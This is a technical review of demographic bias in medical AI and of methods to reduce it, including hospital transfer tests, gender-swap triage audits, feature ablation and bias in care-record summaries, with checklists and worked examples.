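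The test gave false alarms at about the expected 5% rate on random halves of the same dataset, where no shift existed. It also found a shift that the researchers created deliberately.

They first applied the test to a model that identified skin conditions from photographs, trained on 12,024 cases from a remote dermatology service in two American states. They counted a prediction as accurate if the correct condition was among the model's top three suggestions. The largest difference in accuracy between age groups was 1.05 percentage points on new American patients and 12.86 points on 1,843 cases from Colombia.

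The test detected all three components of shift. The Colombian patients were older, with a median age of 44 compared with 40. Three of the 27 diagnostic categories differed in frequency even after adjustment for age and sex. The images also differed. For example, among older women with one type of benign growth, the median number of photographs per case was five in Colombia and three in the United States. So none of the conditions for fairness to carry over were met, and correcting for age alone would have left two of the three changes in place.

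The other case involved a move between units of a single Boston hospital. A model used the first 24 hours of intensive care records to predict whether a patient would stay more than three days. The researchers developed it on 17,641 patients from general units and tested it on 10,442 from cardiac units. The largest accuracy gap between age groups was about 7 points in both settings, but the model performed relatively badly for patients aged 45 to 64 in the general units and relatively well for that age group in the cardiac units.

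The researchers then adjusted the model's outputs to achieve equalized odds between age groups in the general units.

| Gap between age groups | General units | Cardiac units |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, before | about 7 points | about 7 points |
| Accuracy, after | 0.8 points | 11.4 points |
| Equalized odds, after | almost 0 | 16 points, up from 5 |

The adjustment offset errors that followed a different pattern in the cardiac units, so it widened the gap there. The test had found differences in age, sex, earlier illnesses and treatments, but no significant difference in length of stay once it accounted for the other variables. Schrouff and colleagues point to the reason for admission, which influences nearly everything else in the record. It was not recorded, so the model did not have it and weighting could not adjust for it.

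The images a model receives can also change without a move to another hospital. Wohlrapp, Bubeck and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Impact of Medical Image Reconstruction on Downstream AI Fairness*, studied software that uses AI to clean up noisy scans, such as low-dose X-rays. They fed the cleaned X-rays to a diagnostic model trained on the originals. Its average AUROC changed by only about 1%. But across 36 combinations of disease and software, the equalized-odds gap between the sexes widened significantly in 8 and never narrowed significantly. The gap between age groups widened in 4 and narrowed in 8. Most changes were modest, though some reached about 5 points. Reweighing and a fairness penalty, applied to the cleaning software, had limited effect. A hospital that monitored only AUROC after installing such software would miss these changes.

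### Checks before using a model at a new hospital

Few developers have published this kind of evidence. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026) reviewed 78 studies of models that recognise standard views in pregnancy scans. Only 27 tested the model at another centre, where accuracy fell by a median of 6.4 points. Eleven compared groups of patients, and none tested a fix prospectively. A hospital will therefore usually have to do its own checks:

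1. **Compare the two settings.** Ask the developer for the age, sex and ethnic mix of the training patients, the disease rate in each group, the equipment and image-processing software, and the way doctors confirmed the diagnosis.
2. **Run the model silently.** Record its outputs on local patients without showing them to doctors. Compare each group's flag rate with the developer's figures and calculate the implied base rates. An impossible or implausible value is a reason to stop.
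3. **Label a local sample.** Have clinicians confirm the outcomes, because labels that software extracts from reports may be wrong. Include extra patients from small groups, so that each group has enough ill patients to measure sensitivity.
4. **Test the version with the fix and the version without it.** Report sensitivity, false positive rate and calibration for each group at the threshold the hospital will use. In the intensive care example, only this comparison would have shown that the fix made the cardiac units' gap worse.
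5. **Find out which group changed.** Subtract each group's results at the original hospital from its local results. If one group accounts for most of the new gap, examine its images and labels first.

The response depends on what has changed.

| What differs at the new hospital | What should carry over | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Only the mix of groups | Results within each group | Keep the model, but recheck any group that was too small to test before |
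| Only disease frequency within groups | Sensitivity and false positive rate | Recalibrate the scores for each group and recheck positive predictive value |
| Equipment or image processing | Nothing is guaranteed | Match the original settings if possible, then repeat the local test |
| How doctors record the diagnosis | Possibly true performance, but not measured performance | Relabel a sample from both hospitals to the same standard |
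| Several of these | Nothing is guaranteed | Refit the fix on local patients, or do not use the model |

Recalibrating a model for a new disease frequency is simple if nothing else has changed. The hospital multiplies a patient's predicted odds by the new odds of disease in the group and divides by the old odds. In group B of the example above, the base rate falls from 20% to 10%, so a predicted risk of 40% becomes 23%. With a treatment threshold of 30%, the patient would no longer qualify.

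Further training may not solve the harder cases. *Cross-modal bias in medical vision-language models* (Mehda, Oishi and colleagues, 2026), a review of models that learn from images and text together, describes an audit of four such models for chest X-rays. Every method of further training raised accuracy, but the gaps between groups stayed the same or widened. Mehda and colleagues treat this as a strong hypothesis rather than a settled result, because the audit was small and preliminary. A hospital that trains a model further on its own images should repeat steps 3 and 4 afterwards.

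The hospital should keep monitoring each group's results after the model passes the checks, because scanners, software, referral patterns and diagnostic rules all change. It should repeat the local test after any such change, even if overall accuracy stays the same.

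## Debiasing language models that make clinical decisions

Some language models make clinical decisions, such as assigning a triage level or recommending a painkiller. Researchers can test these decisions with counterfactual swaps, as they do in hiring, by changing the patient's race or gender in a case description. The flip rate is the share of swaps that change the decision.

### How biased current models are

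Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, reviewed 24 studies from before August 2024, and 22 reported bias. Seven of the 24 tested a fix, and six reported smaller disparities. The reviewers warn that studies with negative results are published less often. Many of the studies used models that are now several generations old, such as GPT-3 and BERT.

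A November 2026 audit of how language models manage pain found very little bias. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, gave 17 models descriptions of patients in pain and varied the patient's race and sex, which the text either stated or implied through a name. They made 1,386 comparisons with a white man with the same condition, and none was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. In 237 of 238 comparisons on the main set of 50 cases, they could rule out a difference in pain ratings of more than a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale. The evidence on opioids was less precise. In 9 of 238 comparisons, they could not rule out a gap of more than 10 percentage points in how often the model offered an opioid. Six differences within single models were significant under a less strict correction, and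 all six favoured Black patients.

The choice of model affected the recommendations far more than the patient's identity did. For the same white male patients, the share of answers recommending the high opioid dose ranged from 6% to 93% depending on the model. Gemma 3 12B recommended it about 25 percentage points more often when it ran through an outside service than when a compressed copy ran on a local computer. A hospital therefore needs to test the exact version it will use.

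The choice of names can also make an audit's results misleading. One of the two white male names, Greg Baker, accounted for nearly all of the apparent gap in Gemma 3's pain ratings, which were slightly lower for white men than for every other group.

### Gender swaps in emergency triage

The same researchers found larger effects in triage. For *EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026), they built 9,368 short case descriptions from the records of a Boston emergency department. Each combined an invented first name with a real patient's age, gender, complaint, vital signs and medication. The models assigned each case a level on the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from 1 (needs resuscitation) to 5 (not urgent).

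All but 22 cases had a second version in which the patient had the other gender and a name to match. Those 22 involved conditions that only one sex can have, such as prostate problems. Five models answered every case under four experimental conditions, producing 374,275 answers. The table shows the flip rates.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Fairness instruction | Step-by-step reasoning | Name, age and gender removed |
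|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.7% | 11.7% | 11.6% | 0.5% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 43.8% | 48.9% | 63.9% | 63.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.3% | 57.5% | 11.9% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 12.7% | 34.3% | 46.9% | 13.5% |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 9.9% | 38.1% | 46.9% | 4.8% |

A flip rate does not show which group is worse off. With the ordinary prompt, DeepSeek gave the less urgent level to the woman 2.15 times as often as to the man. For chest pain, 91 flips went against the woman and 10 against the man. Gemini's ratio was 1.34 overall and 4.83 for chest pain. Nemotron had by far the highest flip rate, but its flips went against men slightly more often than against women.

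### What blinding achieves

Blinding a model means removing demographic details from the text before the model reads it. Without name, age and gender, the twins in this study are identical, so any remaining flips must come from the model answering the same text differently on different runs. This can happen even at settings meant to prevent it.

Blinding cut Gemini's flip rate from 11.7% to 0.5%, close to the 0.4% of answers that changed when the researchers ran about 500 cases twice. Gemini's agreement with the hospital's triage levels barely fell, from 0.598 to 0.584 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Blinding removed about half of GPT-4.1 Nano's flips.

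The other three models flipped about as often on identical texts as on texts that differed in gender, or more often, so their original flip rates may be mostly noise. Nemotron's 43.8% is weak evidence of a gender effect if the model also gives identical texts different levels 63.5% of the time. Blinded texts contain less information and may produce less stable answers, so running the ordinary prompt twice would be a better check, but Young and Matthews did this only for Gemini.

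DeepSeek's bias against women is real, however. Noise should flip decisions against women and men equally often, but DeepSeek's flips went against women 2.15 times as often as against men. When blinding made the twin cases identical, that ratio fell to 1.00, so blinding removed the bias even though the overall flip rate hardly changed.

Removing age also removes information that triage needs, which may explain part of the fall in agreement with human triage, from 0.535 to 0.446 for DeepSeek and from 0.436 to 0.208 for Nemotron. The researchers also tried removing only name and gender, and concluded that part of DeepSeek's bias comes from age. But they compared the blinded text with the original, not the twins with each other. Without name and gender, the twins are identical whether or not the text gives their age, so this test cannot show that any gender bias remained.

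Swap tests also miss some of the bias that remains after blinding. A medication or the way a symptom is described can reveal a patient's gender, and both versions of the case contain these clues.

### Fairness instructions and step-by-step reasoning

The fairness instruction told the models to consider only clinical severity and to ignore age, gender, race and name. It lowered Gemini's ratio from 1.34 to 1.10 with no loss of agreement, but DeepSeek's ratio stayed above 2. The flip rate roughly tripled or quadrupled in Mistral and GPT-4.1 Nano. Young and Matthews suggest that the instruction draws attention to the patient's demographics. The instruction may instead have made the answers less stable, and only repeat runs could distinguish between the two explanations.

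Step-by-step reasoning did worse. The models had to assess the complaint, the vital signs and the likely need for resources before choosing a triage level. Flip rates rose in four of the five models, and agreement with human triage fell in all five, by 0.13 to 0.59. Gemini's flip rate stayed the same only because it put 93% of patients at level 1, which left little room for flips.

An earlier study by Kaneko and colleagues, which Young and Matthews cite, found that step-by-step reasoning reduced gender bias in general-purpose tasks. Young and Matthews think that in triage, a model that lists risk factors one by one treats each as a reason for more urgency. Because the prompt called for numbered steps, a program that extracts the triage levels could produce a similar result by mistaking a step number for a level. If nearly every patient is recorded at level 1, a developer should read some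 of the answers before concluding that the reasoning is the cause.

The result may not apply to models with built-in reasoning. In the pain audit, Young and Matthews switched this reasoning on and off in several models. Doing so changed average pain ratings by up to about half a point but rarely changed the differences between groups.

### Why a calibrated model can still change its answer

DeepSeek showed the strongest bias against women in the triage swaps, but it was well calibrated by gender. Among patients at the same triage level, the share later admitted to the hospital differed by at most 1.3 percentage points between women and men.

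An example shows how both can be true. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women arrive with the same range of illnesses. The model puts 500 men at level 2, of whom 58% need a hospital bed, and 500 at level 3, of whom 43% do. It sorts the women the same way, except that it moves 44 borderline women from level 2 to level 3 because of their gender. Half of those 44 need a bed.

| Patients who need a bed | Men | Women |
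|---|---|---|
| Level 2 | 290 of 500 (58.0%) | 268 of 456 (58.8%) |
| Level 3 | 215 of 500 (43.0%) | 237 of 544 (43.6%) |

The largest calibration gap is 0.8 points, although 4.4% of the women wait longer because of their gender. Borderline patients have risks between the averages of the two levels, so moving a few of them hardly changes either average. The 4.4% matches DeepSeek's results, since a 12% flip rate with a ratio of 2.15 means that 8.2% of swaps went against the woman and 3.8% against the man, a difference of 4.4 points.

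Calibration compares different people assigned the same level, so a hospital that checked only calibration would miss this bias. Swapping a patient's sex can reveal it by comparing the levels that the same person would receive as a woman and as a man. The reported calibration figures may also make the models look better than they are, because Young and Matthews do not say whether the figures include the sex-swapped copies of patients. If they do, the same patients count as both women and men, which would bring the rates for the two groups closer together.

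### Switching off a race feature

Activation editing, which changes a model's internal state as it runs, greatly reduced bias in realistic hiring tests. *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?* (Ahsan and Wallace, 2025) tested a version of it on clinical tasks, using a sparse autoencoder.

Many concepts overlap in the numbers that make up an activation. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that rewrites this list of numbers as a much longer one, here with about 16,000 entries called features, and then rebuilds the original list from it. Its training favours solutions in which only a few features are active at once, so each feature tends to respond to one recognisable concept. Ahsan and Wallace looked for race in two sizes of the Gemma 2 model:

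1. They ran the hospital discharge summaries of Black and white patients through the model and recorded each feature's highest value in each summary.
2. They trained a simple classifier to predict the patient's race from these values and chose the feature with the largest weight.
3. They checked which words activated that feature.
4. To switch it off, they set its value to zero, rebuilt the list of numbers and let the model continue.

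The feature responded to "Black" and "African-American", but also to cocaine use, imprisonment and gunshot wounds. When the researchers strengthened it, the share of patients whom the model judged likely to become belligerent rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Strengthening the features for white patients changed the share by −1 and +9 points, respectively. None of the models' explanations mentioned race. The effect was large partly because the researchers chose a strength that produced many such answers without garbling the text.

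They then asked the models to invent patients with a given condition. The table shows the share of invented patients who were Black.

| Condition and model | No fix | Prompt against stereotypes | Feature switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse, 2B | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| High blood pressure in pregnancy, 2B | 85% | 71% | 52% |
| Uterine fibroids, 9B | 99% | 84% | 73% |

Ahsan and Wallace count a lower share as better, but the right share depends on how common each condition is in each group. Fibroids, for instance, are more common in Black women.

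The method largely failed on more realistic tasks. The researchers took real hospital notes, stated the patient's race as Black or white, and asked whether the patient was at risk of one of these conditions. They also asked whether patients in written pain cases should get medication. Race shifted the answer in all five combinations of task and model. The largest shift was for fibroids, where a 50% chance of "yes" for a white patient would become 62% for a Black patient with the same note.

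The researchers switched off every race-related feature they had found, seven in the smaller model and nine in the larger, but this had no effect on the shift in three of the five combinations. For fibroids, it would lower the figure only from 62% to 61%. A plain instruction not to make assumptions based on race reduced the shift in four of the five combinations, though it overcorrected for cocaine abuse.

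Ahsan and Wallace suggest that race is easy to isolate when a model invents a patient, but is mixed with clinical concepts when the model reads a long note. If so, removing race would also remove some of those concepts. Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025) support this explanation in *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*. In three models, they could locate gender in specific parts of the network and change it reliably, whereas race was more spread out.

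The type of edit may matter as well. In the hiring tests, Karvonen and Marks edited every layer. Ahsan and Wallace edited one layer and saw no improvement when they tried five. Testing both methods on the same clinical notes could show whether the task or the method explains the different results.

### Reducing one bias and adding another

Fine-tuning changes the model permanently, and it can shift bias from one attribute to another. *How Can We Diagnose and Treat Bias in Large Language Models* (Benkirane, Kay and Perez-Ortiz, 2024) fine-tuned GPT-4o mini on difficult diagnostic cases from the medical journal *JAMA*, with genders and ethnicities balanced. The table shows how many percentage points higher or lower the model's accuracy was than on the same cases with no gender or ethnicity stated.

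| Stated group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Woman | +2.5 | −2.5 |
| Man | +0.9 | −3.5 |
| Arab | −1.0 | +5.5 |
| Asian | −3.5 | +2.5 |
| Black | +2.5 | −2.4 |
| Hispanic | −1.5 | +2.5 |
| White | −3.5 | +1.5 |

The gap between women and men narrowed from 1.6 to 1.0 points, and a broader measure of gender skew fell almost to zero. But stating either gender now lowered accuracy. Across ethnic groups, the gap between the highest and lowest accuracy widened from about 6 to 8 points, and accuracy for Black patients went from the highest to the lowest.

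Prompts were no more reliable. Adding a fairness instruction lowered GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy by 3 to 4 points for male patients, female patients and patients of unstated gender. Other models' accuracy rose or fell by smaller amounts.

### Showing the model its past mistakes

Case-based prompting gives a model an example to help it correct its judgement. Zhang, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Fairness of Large Language Model–Based ICU Mortality Prediction via Case-Based Prompting*, used Qwen3-32B to predict which intensive care patients would die in hospital. For each new patient, their program searched about 400 of the model's earlier errors for a similar patient and added that case, with its true outcome, to the prompt. The program found a close enough match about 70% of the time.

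AUROC rose from 0.806 to 0.873, and the gaps between groups shrank. The table shows the share of deaths the model failed to predict.

| Group | Ordinary prompt | Fairness instruction | Past case added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 30.6% | 33.6% | 25.9% |
| Women | 22.3% | 26.7% | 25.6% |
| White patients | 25.1% | 30.9% | 25.3% |
| Black patients | 19.3% | 23.5% | 24.8% |

The gap between white and Black patients fell from 5.8 to 0.5 points through levelling down, because the model missed more deaths among Black patients. The gap between the sexes closed partly because the model found more of the deaths among men and partly because it missed more among women. The fairness instruction alone increased missed deaths in all four groups.

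The paper's figures are also inconsistent. It reports an overall sensitivity of 85% for case-based prompting, but miss rates of about 25% imply about 75%. An ordinary machine learning model trained on the same data had nearly the same AUROC (0.866) and a smaller squared error, so a hospital whose data are already in a table has little reason to use a language model for this task.

The method also uses race and sex to choose the past case. In one example, the model lowered an Asian man's estimated risk of death from 55% to 45%, partly because of a past tendency to overestimate risk in non-white patients. Because this correction depends on race, it would fail a swap test even if it made the estimate more accurate.

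### When the answer should change

A swap test counts every changed answer as an error, but in medicine some answers should change. A young woman with lower abdominal pain may have an ectopic pregnancy, a life-threatening condition that a man with the same symptoms cannot have. A haemoglobin level can be normal for a woman and low for a man. Young and Matthews excluded 22 cases of this kind, but those were only the most obvious ones.

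Accurate risk estimates sometimes also have to change with the patient's gender. If 30% of men and 20% of women with the same findings have a disease, a calibrated model that uses sex would lower its estimate from 30% to 20% when someone changes the patient from a man to a woman.

Whether an attribute matters depends on the question as well as the disease. If a doctor asks whether a note contains evidence of fibroids, the answer should depend on that patient's history, not on the higher rate of fibroids among Black women. If the doctor asks for a risk estimate before any examination, that rate may be useful, as race was in the diabetes screening model. Ahsan and Wallace therefore wanted to remove the influence of race only from tasks where it is irrelevant, because removing it everywhere could make a model ignore clinical features associated with race.

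The direction and age pattern of these flips are also hard to defend on medical grounds. Pregnancy would justify more urgency for some women with abdominal pain, yet DeepSeek gave the woman the less urgent level 2.41 times as often as the man. Men have more heart attacks, especially at younger ages, which might justify DeepSeek's bias in chest pain. But Gemini, which had a similar bias in chest pain, showed the opposite age pattern across all complaints, with a ratio of 0.91 for patients under 45 and 2.13 for those aged 65 or over.

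Clinicians can sort test cases by the role of the attribute before anyone sees the model's answers. If they wait until afterwards, they can too easily find a medical reason for any answer that changed when the attribute was changed.

| Role of the attribute | Example | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | Race, in pain relief for a broken leg | The answer changes no more often than on a repeat run |
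| Changes the right answer | Sex, in reading a haemoglobin result | The answer changes in the direction that clinicians specified |
| Disputed or unknown | Race, in estimating the risk of a disease | Calibration and missed cases, with and without the attribute, against confirmed outcomes |

Blinding and switching off a feature are poor choices for the second group of cases because they remove the attribute for every purpose. The fairness instruction in the triage study had a similar flaw because it told the models to ignore age. A narrower instruction could let models use age and sex only where they affect the likely diagnosis or the meaning of a test result, but none of these studies tested one.

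A hospital could also run the model twice on each patient, with and without name and gender, and have a nurse review the cases where the model assigns different levels. Removing name and gender changed the level DeepSeek assigned in 12.9% of cases, so the nurse would review about one patient in eight.

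## Debiasing medical summaries

A counterfactual swap can show directly whether a patient's gender affects a triage level, because the triage level is itself a decision. A summary leaves the decision to its reader. Summaries are most useful to staff who don't know the patient, who are also the least able to notice what is missing.

### What makes a summary unfair

A summary can treat groups unequally in at least four ways.

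| Problem | Example | What to compare between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | The summary leaves out a recent fall | Share of important facts missing from the summary |
| Milder description | "Unable to wash" becomes "needs some help with washing" | Share of needs that sound less severe than in the record |
| Stigmatising wording | "Claims to be in pain" | Share of summaries that blame, doubt or disparage the patient |
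| Invention | The summary adds a diagnosis | Share of statements that the record does not support |

Wording can affect treatment even when the facts are right. According to *Detecting stigmatizing language in clinical notes with large language models*, clinicians view a patient more negatively, and are less likely to treat them appropriately, when the patient is called a "substance abuser" rather than described as having "substance use disorder". Patients in the United States also have a legal right to read their notes online, so they may see such terms.

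A swap test that compares only a model's decisions can miss bias in the accompanying text. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) warns that a model may give the same answer for two patients but add assumptions about one patient's lifestyle, pain or willingness to follow treatment.

### Why equalized odds does not fit

Equalized odds compares yes-or-no flags with a known outcome, but a record has many acceptable summaries. *FairLLaVA* (Bhosale, Wasi and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI-written radiology reports, points out that many phrasings can express the same finding and that an omission can do as much harm as an error.

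For a summary, the nearest equivalent of sensitivity is the share of the record's facts that it keeps. But a summary has to leave things out, so someone must decide which facts matter. If summaries of men's and women's records both keep half the facts, but the men's omit visiting times and the women's omit diagnoses, the rates are equal despite a serious difference in what is lost.

The false positive rate is harder to adapt to summaries. It divides false alarms by the number of healthy patients, and the equivalent of that number for a summary would be the number of things that are not true of the patient, which has no limit. The share of the summary's statements that the record does not support is easier to measure. It is the counterpart of the share of flagged patients who are healthy, so it corresponds to positive predictive value and not to either part of equalized odds.

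### Care records of 617 older people

Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in Large Language Models in long-term care*, tested four models on social workers' descriptions of older people's care needs, taken from a London local authority's records. Each description was 200 to 500 words long. Rickman removed texts that mentioned domestic violence or sex-specific body parts, because swapping the gender would change their meaning. Llama 3 then corrected the spelling in the remaining texts and rewrote each one with the other gender. A program kept only pairs whose matching sentences had the same number of words, not counting gendered words. This left 617 pairs, 361 of them originally about women.

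The models were BART and T5, both from 2019, and the 2024 models Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B. Each summarised both versions of every text at six length settings, which produced 29,616 summaries. Rickman compared their sentiment, topics and word choice.

Rickman first tried three sentiment tools on the original pairs. One tool scored otherwise identical texts differently for men and women, so Rickman dropped it. The tool's bias could otherwise have been mistaken for bias in the summarising models. The other two tools both rated Gemma's summaries as more positive for women than for men. A summary also sounds more positive when it leaves out illnesses, so these ratings don't necessarily show a bias in women's favour.

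To compare topics, Rickman counted words from lists about health and appearance.

| Words about | Gemma: women, men | Llama 3: women, men |
|---|---|---|
| Physical health | 14,391, 15,065 | 13,696, 13,618 |
| Mental health | 3,351, 3,623 | 2,930, 2,912 |
| Physical appearance | 1,832, 2,014 | 1,854, 1,844 |

Gemma used 5% more words about physical health and 8% more about mental health for men than for women. All three of Gemma's gender differences were statistically significant, and none of Llama 3's were. The test probably overstates the certainty, because it treated every word as independent even though the six summaries of each record overlap. However, Rickman found the same contrast between the two models on about 400 synthetic notes.

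Gemma also described similar needs more directly for men. It used "disabled" 18 times for men and once for women, and "unable" 373 times for men and 276 times for women. It used "despite" more often for women, typically to say that a woman managed well despite her impairments. In one pair of summaries, the man's listed delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the woman's mentioned only "health complications".

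Such a difference could arise because the model left out women's illnesses or because it invented illnesses for men. Rickman searched the texts for 54 medical terms and found only 18 invented ones across all the summaries, 11 about women and 7 about men. Gemma's gap therefore came mainly from omissions.

Llama 3 showed no significant gender differences on any measure, so switching models may be the simplest fix. But Llama 3 prepared the texts, which might have made them easier for it to summarise consistently. The study also didn't test whether care workers would act differently after reading the summaries. Rickman notes that a difference too rare to be significant could still matter to one person. For example, BART added to one woman's summary that she made "unwise decisions about her care needs" and left this out of the man's.

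### Generated notes and research summaries

Clinicians often check AI-written text before it enters a record, but their edits may not make it fairer. *Understanding Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Documentation* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) examines tools that draft notes from doctor-patient conversations. It compares 66,297 sections of these drafts with the versions that clinicians finalised. The share containing at least one term from a list of stigmatising language rose from 21.4% before editing to 24.0% after. These overall rates don't show whether the terms appeared more often for some groups of patients.

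*LLMs Do Not See Age* (Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues, 2025) examines omissions in summaries of medical research. A treatment that is safe for adults may harm children, so a summary should say whom the researchers studied. The paper's dataset, DemogSummary, contains 44 systematic reviews of research on children, adults or older adults, and about 1,200 of the studies they cover. Three models summarised the studies' abstracts, first with an ordinary prompt and then with one that named the age group. The table shows, for each model and prompt, the share of age details in the published review's abstract that also appeared in the model's summary.

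| Model | Children | Adults | Older adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 84%, 87% | 81%, 62% | 92%, 85% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 97%, 89% | 78%, 93% | 98%, 98% |
| Longformer | 91%, 91% | 45%, 45% | 95%, 95% |

With the ordinary prompt, all three models kept the fewest details about adults. Naming the age group helped Qwen with adults but made GPT-4.1 Nano worse. Naming the group also led Qwen to add more unsupported details about adults and children. The size of that increase is uncertain because the paper defines its measure of unsupported details as a share, yet reports some values above 1. The paper also counts a detail as unsupported if the published abstract lacks it, even if an underlying study contains it.

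These results are weaker evidence of bias than Rickman's because each age group had different source texts. The models may have kept fewer details about adults because of what those 14 reviews were about. *Whose Story Gets Told?* (2026), in which psychologists examined summaries of people's life stories, reports a different kind of imbalance, with summaries emphasizing work for Black women and leisure for white women. Larger models did not necessarily do better.

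### Prompts as a fix

Huijzer and Chen (2025) tested prompts on non-medical summaries in *Discrimination by LLMs*. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o summarised 70 requests, such as applications for a loan or a visa, in English and Dutch. The researchers varied the person's age, gender and background, then hid these details in the summaries. To find out whether any remaining differences mattered, they had a model decide from each summary whether to approve the request.

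Decisions based on the summaries barely differed between groups. The one statistically significant difference, for 25-year-olds in GPT-3.5's English summaries, could be due to chance. But both models were biased when they decided directly on the full requests, so testing a model's decisions for bias doesn't reliably show whether its summaries are biased.

Huijzer and Chen also wrote six prompts to reduce bias in summaries, including one that told the model to use only phrases from the original. They found so little bias in the summaries that they reported the prompts' effect only for decisions, where the best prompt narrowed the gap between groups by about 27%. Their results therefore don't show whether the prompts reduce bias in summaries. The requests were only about 120 words long, which left the models little to omit, so a long patient record could give a different result.

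A prompt can also target the wording of the notes. *Artificial Intolerance* (2026) includes one that tells a model to remove language that blames patients, doubts them or disparages their character, while keeping the note clinically accurate. This rewriting cannot restore facts missing from the note, and it might delete important ones. For example, a model might remove "refused insulin" because it may sound like blame, but the next doctor needs to know that the patient isn't taking it.

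### A training method for radiology reports

FairLLaVA is a model that drafts the findings section of a chest X-ray report. Bhosale and colleagues trained it in a way that resembles adversarial training:

1. A small classifier learns to predict the patient's age group, sex and race from the model's internal state.
2. The training algorithm holds the classifier fixed and adjusts the model until a patient's own internal state reveals their group no better than another patient's does.
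3. The algorithm also trains the model to reproduce the radiologist's report, so that it keeps its clinical knowledge.

The table compares FairLLaVA with LLaVA-Rad, a similar model without the fix. RadGraph-F1 measures how well the findings and their locations match the radiologist's report, and GREEN uses a language model to assess clinically significant errors. Both scores are out of 100. The gap is the best group's score minus the worst group's. The first two rows compare groups of patients who match on the other two attributes, such as age groups among white women.

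| Gap | RadGraph-F1, without and with the fix | GREEN, without and with the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Age, similar patients | 10.38, 7.33 | 17.28, 12.89 |
| Race, similar patients | 3.59, 3.26 | 6.30, 4.78 |
| Age, all patients | 19.97, 5.60 | 16.91, 12.29 |
| Race, all patients | 6.20, 3.50 | 8.02, 9.97 |

The age gap narrowed on every measure. The race gap barely moved on RadGraph-F1 among similar patients, and it widened on GREEN when Bhosale and colleagues compared all patients. The test set had only 87 reports for patients under 45 and 51 for Hispanic patients, so the gap estimates are imprecise. Average quality also fell slightly, from 29.8 to 28.5 on RadGraph-F1 and from 35.8 to 34.3 on GREEN, so levelling down may explain part of the improvement.

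The method did much less on PadChest, a collection of X-rays with Spanish reports, even though the researchers trained the model on it too. The age gap on GREEN fell only from 31.5 to 30.5.

The paper's headline measure makes the gains look larger. It divides the average score by 1 plus the gap:

- LLaVA-Rad, RadGraph-F1 by sex: 29.80 / (1 + 2.23) = 9.2
- FairLLaVA, RadGraph-F1 by sex: 28.52 / (1 + 0.47) = 19.4

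The measure doubled, although the gap between groups fell by less than 2 points and the reports were slightly worse on average. A hospital should look at each group's score instead of this measure. Even those scores only measure agreement with radiologists, so a model that copied the radiologists' omissions for one group would score well.

Some report-writing models may not need such a fix. *Scaling medical imaging report generation with multimodal reinforcement learning* (2026) found no statistically significant differences between groups. But its model's reports averaged 1.13 on a quality score for white women and 0.92 for non-white women, so the test may have been too small to confirm a real gap.

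### No test of transfer to patient summaries

Searches of arXiv and PubMed found no study that took a debiasing method validated on another task and tested it on summaries of patient records. In the closest study, Ahsan and Wallace tried activation editing on hospital notes, but they measured yes-or-no answers, not summaries. The edit worked on invented patients but mostly failed on real notes.

Their data also suggest that hiding race from a summarising model would be difficult. Only 4.3% of the discharge summaries they studied stated the patient's race, but a single internal feature predicted whether a patient was Black or white with an AUROC of 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.72 in the larger one.

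### Testing one record

Suppose a care record describes Mrs Hall, who is 84 and lives alone. A hospital could test how a model summarises her record in five steps:

1. Write a second version about Mr Hall that changes only the name, title and other gendered words.
2. Have the model summarise each version 20 times with the same settings.
3. Ask clinicians who have not seen the summaries to list the facts in the record and mark the essential ones. Latif, Faisal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Robustness of LLM-Based Ambient Scribes for SOAP Note Generation*, similarly split AI-written notes into single facts.
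4. Hide the names and gendered words in the summaries. Then mark each fact as stated, weakened or omitted, and note any inventions.
5. Give the masked summaries to other clinicians, who each see only one version. Ask how soon they would visit and how much care they would arrange.

One pair of summaries might give this result:

| Fact in the record | Essential? | Mr Hall | Mrs Hall |
|---|---|---|---|
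| Two falls in the past month | Yes | Stated | Weakened to "some mobility issues" |
| Cannot reach the toilet alone at night | Yes | Stated | Weakened to "needs some help at night" |
| Lost 6 kg in three months | Yes | Stated | Omitted |
| Often misses doses of a blood thinner | Yes | Stated | Stated |
| Daughter visits on Sundays | No | Omitted | Stated |
| Used to be a teacher | No | Omitted | Omitted |

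Mr Hall's summary states all four essential facts, while Mrs Hall's states only one of them in full. A simple count would not show this difference, because each summary mentions four of the six facts.

The model may summarise the same text differently each time, so this pair alone cannot show that gender was the cause. Suppose the model summarises each record 20 times and omits the weight loss from 4 of Mr Hall's summaries and 11 of Mrs Hall's. The difference is 35 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 28, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference for this record.

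If the clinicians say they would visit Mr Hall within days but Mrs Hall within weeks, the model could delay her care because of her gender. If they would treat both alike, fixing the omission is less urgent, though stigmatising wording is still a problem because Mrs Hall may read it.

### What a fair test of transfer would need

To test whether a fix transfers, researchers would apply one that has worked elsewhere, such as Karvonen and Marks's activation edit for hiring, to many pairs like this one. They would have to choose all the fix's settings before seeing any patient records. An edit tuned on those records might be useful, but its success would not show that the original fix transfers.

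The model's summaries must also show bias before the fix, or there is nothing to reduce, as Huijzer and Chen found. Gemma 7B would qualify, but it dates from 2024, so researchers should first look for bias in the models that hospitals use now.

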